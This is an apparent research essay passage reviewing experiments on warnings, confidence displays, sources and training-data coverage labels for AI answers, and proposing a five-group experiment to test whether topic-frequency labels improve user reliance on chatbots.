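*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, provides the best evidence that a familiarity label can improve decisions. In its experiments, people could adjust an AI system's numerical predictions. People should make larger adjustments to predictions about unusual cases, but participants who saw a mixture of typical and unusual cases adjusted the predictions for both by similar amounts. Their predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of participants who saw only one kind of case.

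Suppose a program predicts house prices, and the best correction is £2,000 for an ordinary house and £20,000 for a castle. Someone who corrects both predictions by £11,000 is wrong by £9,000 each time.

In a second experiment, a warning on unusual cases reduced participants' average error by 35%, an endorsement on typical cases reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. The labels also helped in a third experiment, which included cases only slightly outside the range of the training data. These results are encouraging for a frequency display because the researchers measured the quality of decisions, not just trust, and the endorsement helped as well as the warning.

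However, correcting a number is easier than correcting most of a chatbot's answers. Someone who learns that a castle is unusual can move the estimate in a sensible direction. If a chatbot gives the title of an obscure person's dissertation, a warning doesn't help the user find the correct title, so they have to look it up or do without.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested a score more like Jadair's density label, using programs that look for signs of disease in photographs of skin, recordings of breathing and measurements of movement. A detector compared each input with the program's training data, and the researchers converted the result to a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, scaled so that about 95% of familiar inputs would score at least 90.

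The 192 participants, recruited online, each saw 24 simulated results, half of them with the score. For each result, they said how much they trusted it and whether they would base a medical decision on it. The table gives the effect of showing the score as r, where 0 means no effect and researchers usually consider 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| | All results | High scores | Low scores |
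|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the result** | 0.393 | 0.475 | 0.317 |
| **Willingness to make a medical decision** | 0.178 | 0.200 | 0.158 |

High scores raised participants' trust and low scores reduced it, but the effect on what participants said they would do was less than half as large. The effect was also larger for high scores than for low ones. If most questions in a product get a "well covered" label, the label might mainly make people trust the model more.

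The decisions were hypothetical, and the study did not measure whether the score helped users make more correct decisions. The detectors also worked best on obviously wrong inputs. They almost always caught a photograph of a face given to the skin program, but most users could notice that mistake themselves. The detectors were less reliable on skin photographs from a different medical collection, where the program's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. One detector separated these from familiar photographs with an AUROC of only 0.58, and the other with 0.81. Topics with little coverage in the training data are more like these photographs than like the faces.

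Participants could also see or hear the inputs, so some of the change in trust may have come from their own judgment. Park and colleagues suggest assigning scores at random to help measure the effect of the score itself.

People can also decide where to trust a model before they see individual answers. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to write rules for a program that detects toxic comments. A worker could search for a word, see how the program had handled comments containing it, and decide whether to trust the program on such comments. The rules made the program's reports of toxic comments more accurate. The program and the workers' rules together also did better than rules that people applied without the program when it had trained on comments from the same community, but still did worse when it had trained on different comments.

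These workers looked at the program's behaviour, not at how much training text contained each word. A chatbot could similarly show its measured accuracy on a topic, or a few questions on the topic that it answered wrongly.

### Showing the model's confidence

Telling people that an answer is uncertain can strongly affect whether they rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants read answers from an AI system and chose whether to rely on each one or look it up. They looked up about 90% of answers with hesitant wording, but relied on nearly 90% of both answers with confident wording and plain statements, such as "The answer is (A)". A display that labels only rare topics might therefore lead people to treat every unlabeled answer as reliable.

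When the wording matched Marvin's accuracy, participants learned to use it almost perfectly in about 20 rounds. They then relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hesitant ones, and they averaged 97% accuracy over all rounds. They could only be this accurate because the wording was almost always a correct guide. Counts were a much weaker guide in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so people would find a frequency label harder to learn from. Many chatbot users also never find out whether an answer was right. Bad labels could do lasting harm, since people who had seen misleading wording continued to do worse through several rounds of accurate wording.

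*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,364 people. Two of the groups answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answers, and one of these also saw the model's confidence. The last column shows how far people's average confidence exceeded their accuracy.

| What people saw | Accuracy, before → after | Confidence, before → after | Excess confidence, before → after |
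|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

When people saw the model's confidence, their accuracy rose only slightly more than when they didn't, but their own confidence rose much more. The models in the study were overconfident, so a well-calibrated score might have worked better. But a "well covered" label could also make people overconfident if they take it to mean the answer is right.

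Information about a system can raise trust even when it isn't a confidence score. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), four types of information about a machine-learning system all increased people's trust in its recommendations. A developer who shows topic counts to make users more careful might therefore make them less careful.

In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, partly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. They also put in less effort when the predictions were confident. Users could similarly ignore a frequency label when they have a strong opinion and check less when the label is reassuring.

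### General warnings and sources

The Wisconsin Supreme Court requires warnings to accompany machine advice in court. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* describes a test of these warnings with 878 people in the United States who had jury experience. They judged defendants from fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance that a defendant would reoffend, and their confidence in those estimates, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying who would reoffend. Simplifying the warnings made little difference, even when the researchers also told participants that the machine's accuracy was low.

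A frequency label has an advantage over such warnings because it can vary from one answer to another. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people who report less trust will decide differently.

*PaperTrail* (2026) found a similar gap between trust and reliance with a language model. Its interface links claims in the model's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. Each of 26 participants used both this interface and a simpler one. They trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less with the evidence interface, but their reliance on the model did not differ significantly. The experiment could have been too small to detect a modest change in reliance.

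Sources worked better in a larger experiment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people right and wrong answers from a language model, with or without an explanation and clickable sources:

| | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Adding an explanation** | Increased | Increased |
| **Adding sources** | Increased, but less than with an explanation | Decreased |

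Adding sources therefore reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and a frequency display would need to do the same. But readers can open a source to check a particular claim, which they can't do with a count. In an earlier, smaller study by the same team, people relied less on wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give the answer little support. A large topic count could have the same effect and, unlike a citation, would not give the user a source to check.

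### Whether a coverage label would help

The main reason to show a label is that a fluent answer hides how little training data the model had on the topic. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) suggests that users often trust a language model without checking its answers because they sound plausible. Training can make this worse, since people who rate answers for developers often prefer confident ones whether or not they are right, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). A topic count does not depend on how the answer sounds, so it could warn someone about a confident answer on an obscure subject. For example, a doctor who sees patients with a rare disease every week may not realise how little of the training data is about it.

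A low label can also lead people to reject right answers, and they lose more of these as models improve. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of questions on rare topics. A user who rejects all its answers on these topics rejects 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones out of every 100. But Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, with thinking enabled, recalled about 83% of the rare facts it had stored. For those facts, the same user would reject about five right answers for every wrong one.

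The wording of a low label therefore matters. "Little training text on this topic: check before relying on it" would be more accurate than "probably wrong", and more useful when checking is easy. Even with a good label, a user who has no time to check or no other source still has to choose between an uncertain answer and none.

Even if most answers about common topics are right, a high label gives users less reason to check for the few that are wrong. The lower effort in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment makes this a realistic concern. A display could show only low labels to avoid this, but the result for Marvin's plain statements suggests that people may be reassured when they see no label.

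Few users would know how to interpret a raw count of training documents. BLOOM got many trivia questions wrong even when they had 10,000 relevant documents, which sounds like a lot. A label such as "less training text than for 95% of the questions people ask" would make it easier to compare questions, but it wouldn't measure accuracy. A tested estimate of the percentage of answers the model gets right would be clearer.

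The experiments with language models support showing users sources more than showing confidence. None tested topic frequency, so we don't yet know whether labeling it would do more good than harm.

### An experiment to decide it

Researchers could settle this by testing the display directly. They would need a fully open model so that they could base the labels on real counts. They would randomly assign participants to five groups, all with the same questions and answers:

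1. **No label:** participants see only the answer.
2. **True label:** they also see whether the training data contains a lot or a little about the topic.
3. **Shuffled label:** they see the same labels, but the researchers have randomly reassigned them among the questions.
4. **Model confidence:** they see an estimate based on the model's probabilities instead of a label.
5. **Both signals:** they see the true label and the model's confidence.

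Each participant might judge 20 answers, half on frequent topics and half on rare ones. They would either accept each answer or reject it and look for a better one within a time limit. They would earn money for correct final answers and pay a small amount for each search, to reflect the effort that checking takes in real life. The topics should include some whose frequency people tend to misjudge, because otherwise the group that sees no labels could guess most of them.

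An experiment on familiarity labels must keep the model's natural mix of right and wrong answers. Many experiments show people equal numbers of each. If researchers balanced the answers this way within both frequent and rare topics, the model would be right half the time in each group, and users couldn't use even an accurate familiarity label to judge whether an answer was correct.

The researchers would score each group on the share of the model's wrong answers that participants accept (over-reliance), the share of its right answers that they reject (under-reliance) and the share of questions that they end up answering correctly (final accuracy). They should not use participants' confidence in place of these scores. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people who answered questions from a law school admission test became more confident when they relied on a language model too much or too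 little than when they relied on it appropriately.

The shuffled label is necessary because even a label that contains no information might make people more cautious. Suppose there are 100 answers on frequent topics, of which 80 are right, and 100 on rare topics, of which 40 are right. Without labels, people accept 90% of the answers in both groups. With labels, they accept 95% of the answers marked "a lot" and 60% of those marked "a little", whether or not the labels are true. The table shows the results if people find the right answer in 70% of searches and if they find it in 10%.

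| | No label | Shuffled label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over-reliance** | 90% | 77.5% | 69% |
| **Under-reliance** | 10% | 22.5% | 17% |
| **Final accuracy, 70% of searches succeed** | 61% | 62% | 66% |
| **Final accuracy, 10% of searches succeed** | 55% | 49% | 52% |

Compared with no label, the true label reduces over-reliance by about 21 percentage points. The shuffled label, which contains no information, still reduces it by 12.5 points, so more than half of the apparent benefit comes from people accepting fewer answers overall. Comparing the true label with the shuffled one removes this effect, because both groups see the same number of each label. In that comparison, the true label reduces over-reliance by about 9 points and under-reliance by about 6, because the labels are on the right questions.

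The no-label group is still needed, because a developer has to choose between showing a label and showing nothing. In the last row, final accuracy is higher with the true label than with the shuffled one, but lower than with no label, because people reject right answers and then can't find them again.

Participants might stop believing shuffled labels if they saw "a lot of training text" next to a question about an obscure village. The researchers could reduce this problem by choosing subjects whose frequency is hard to guess, and could ask participants afterwards whether the labels seemed believable. They should also avoid telling participants after each question whether they were right, since participants could then learn that the shuffled labels were useless. At the end, the researchers would have to explain the deception and give participants the right answers.

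Comparing the true and shuffled labels would not require an unusually large experiment. By a standard calculation from the numbers above, each group would need about 410 judgments of wrong answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in over-reliance. Each participant would see about eight wrong answers, so 51 people per group would be enough if all judgments were independent. But judgments by the same person would be correlated, because some people accept almost everything and others are always cautious. With a correlation of 0.2, each group would need about 120 people, or about 600 in total.

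A study comparing model confidence alone with confidence plus the familiarity label would probably need many more people, since the label may add little to the confidence signal developers already have. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points would take about 1,000 people per group. This comparison matters most to a developer deciding whether to build the index.
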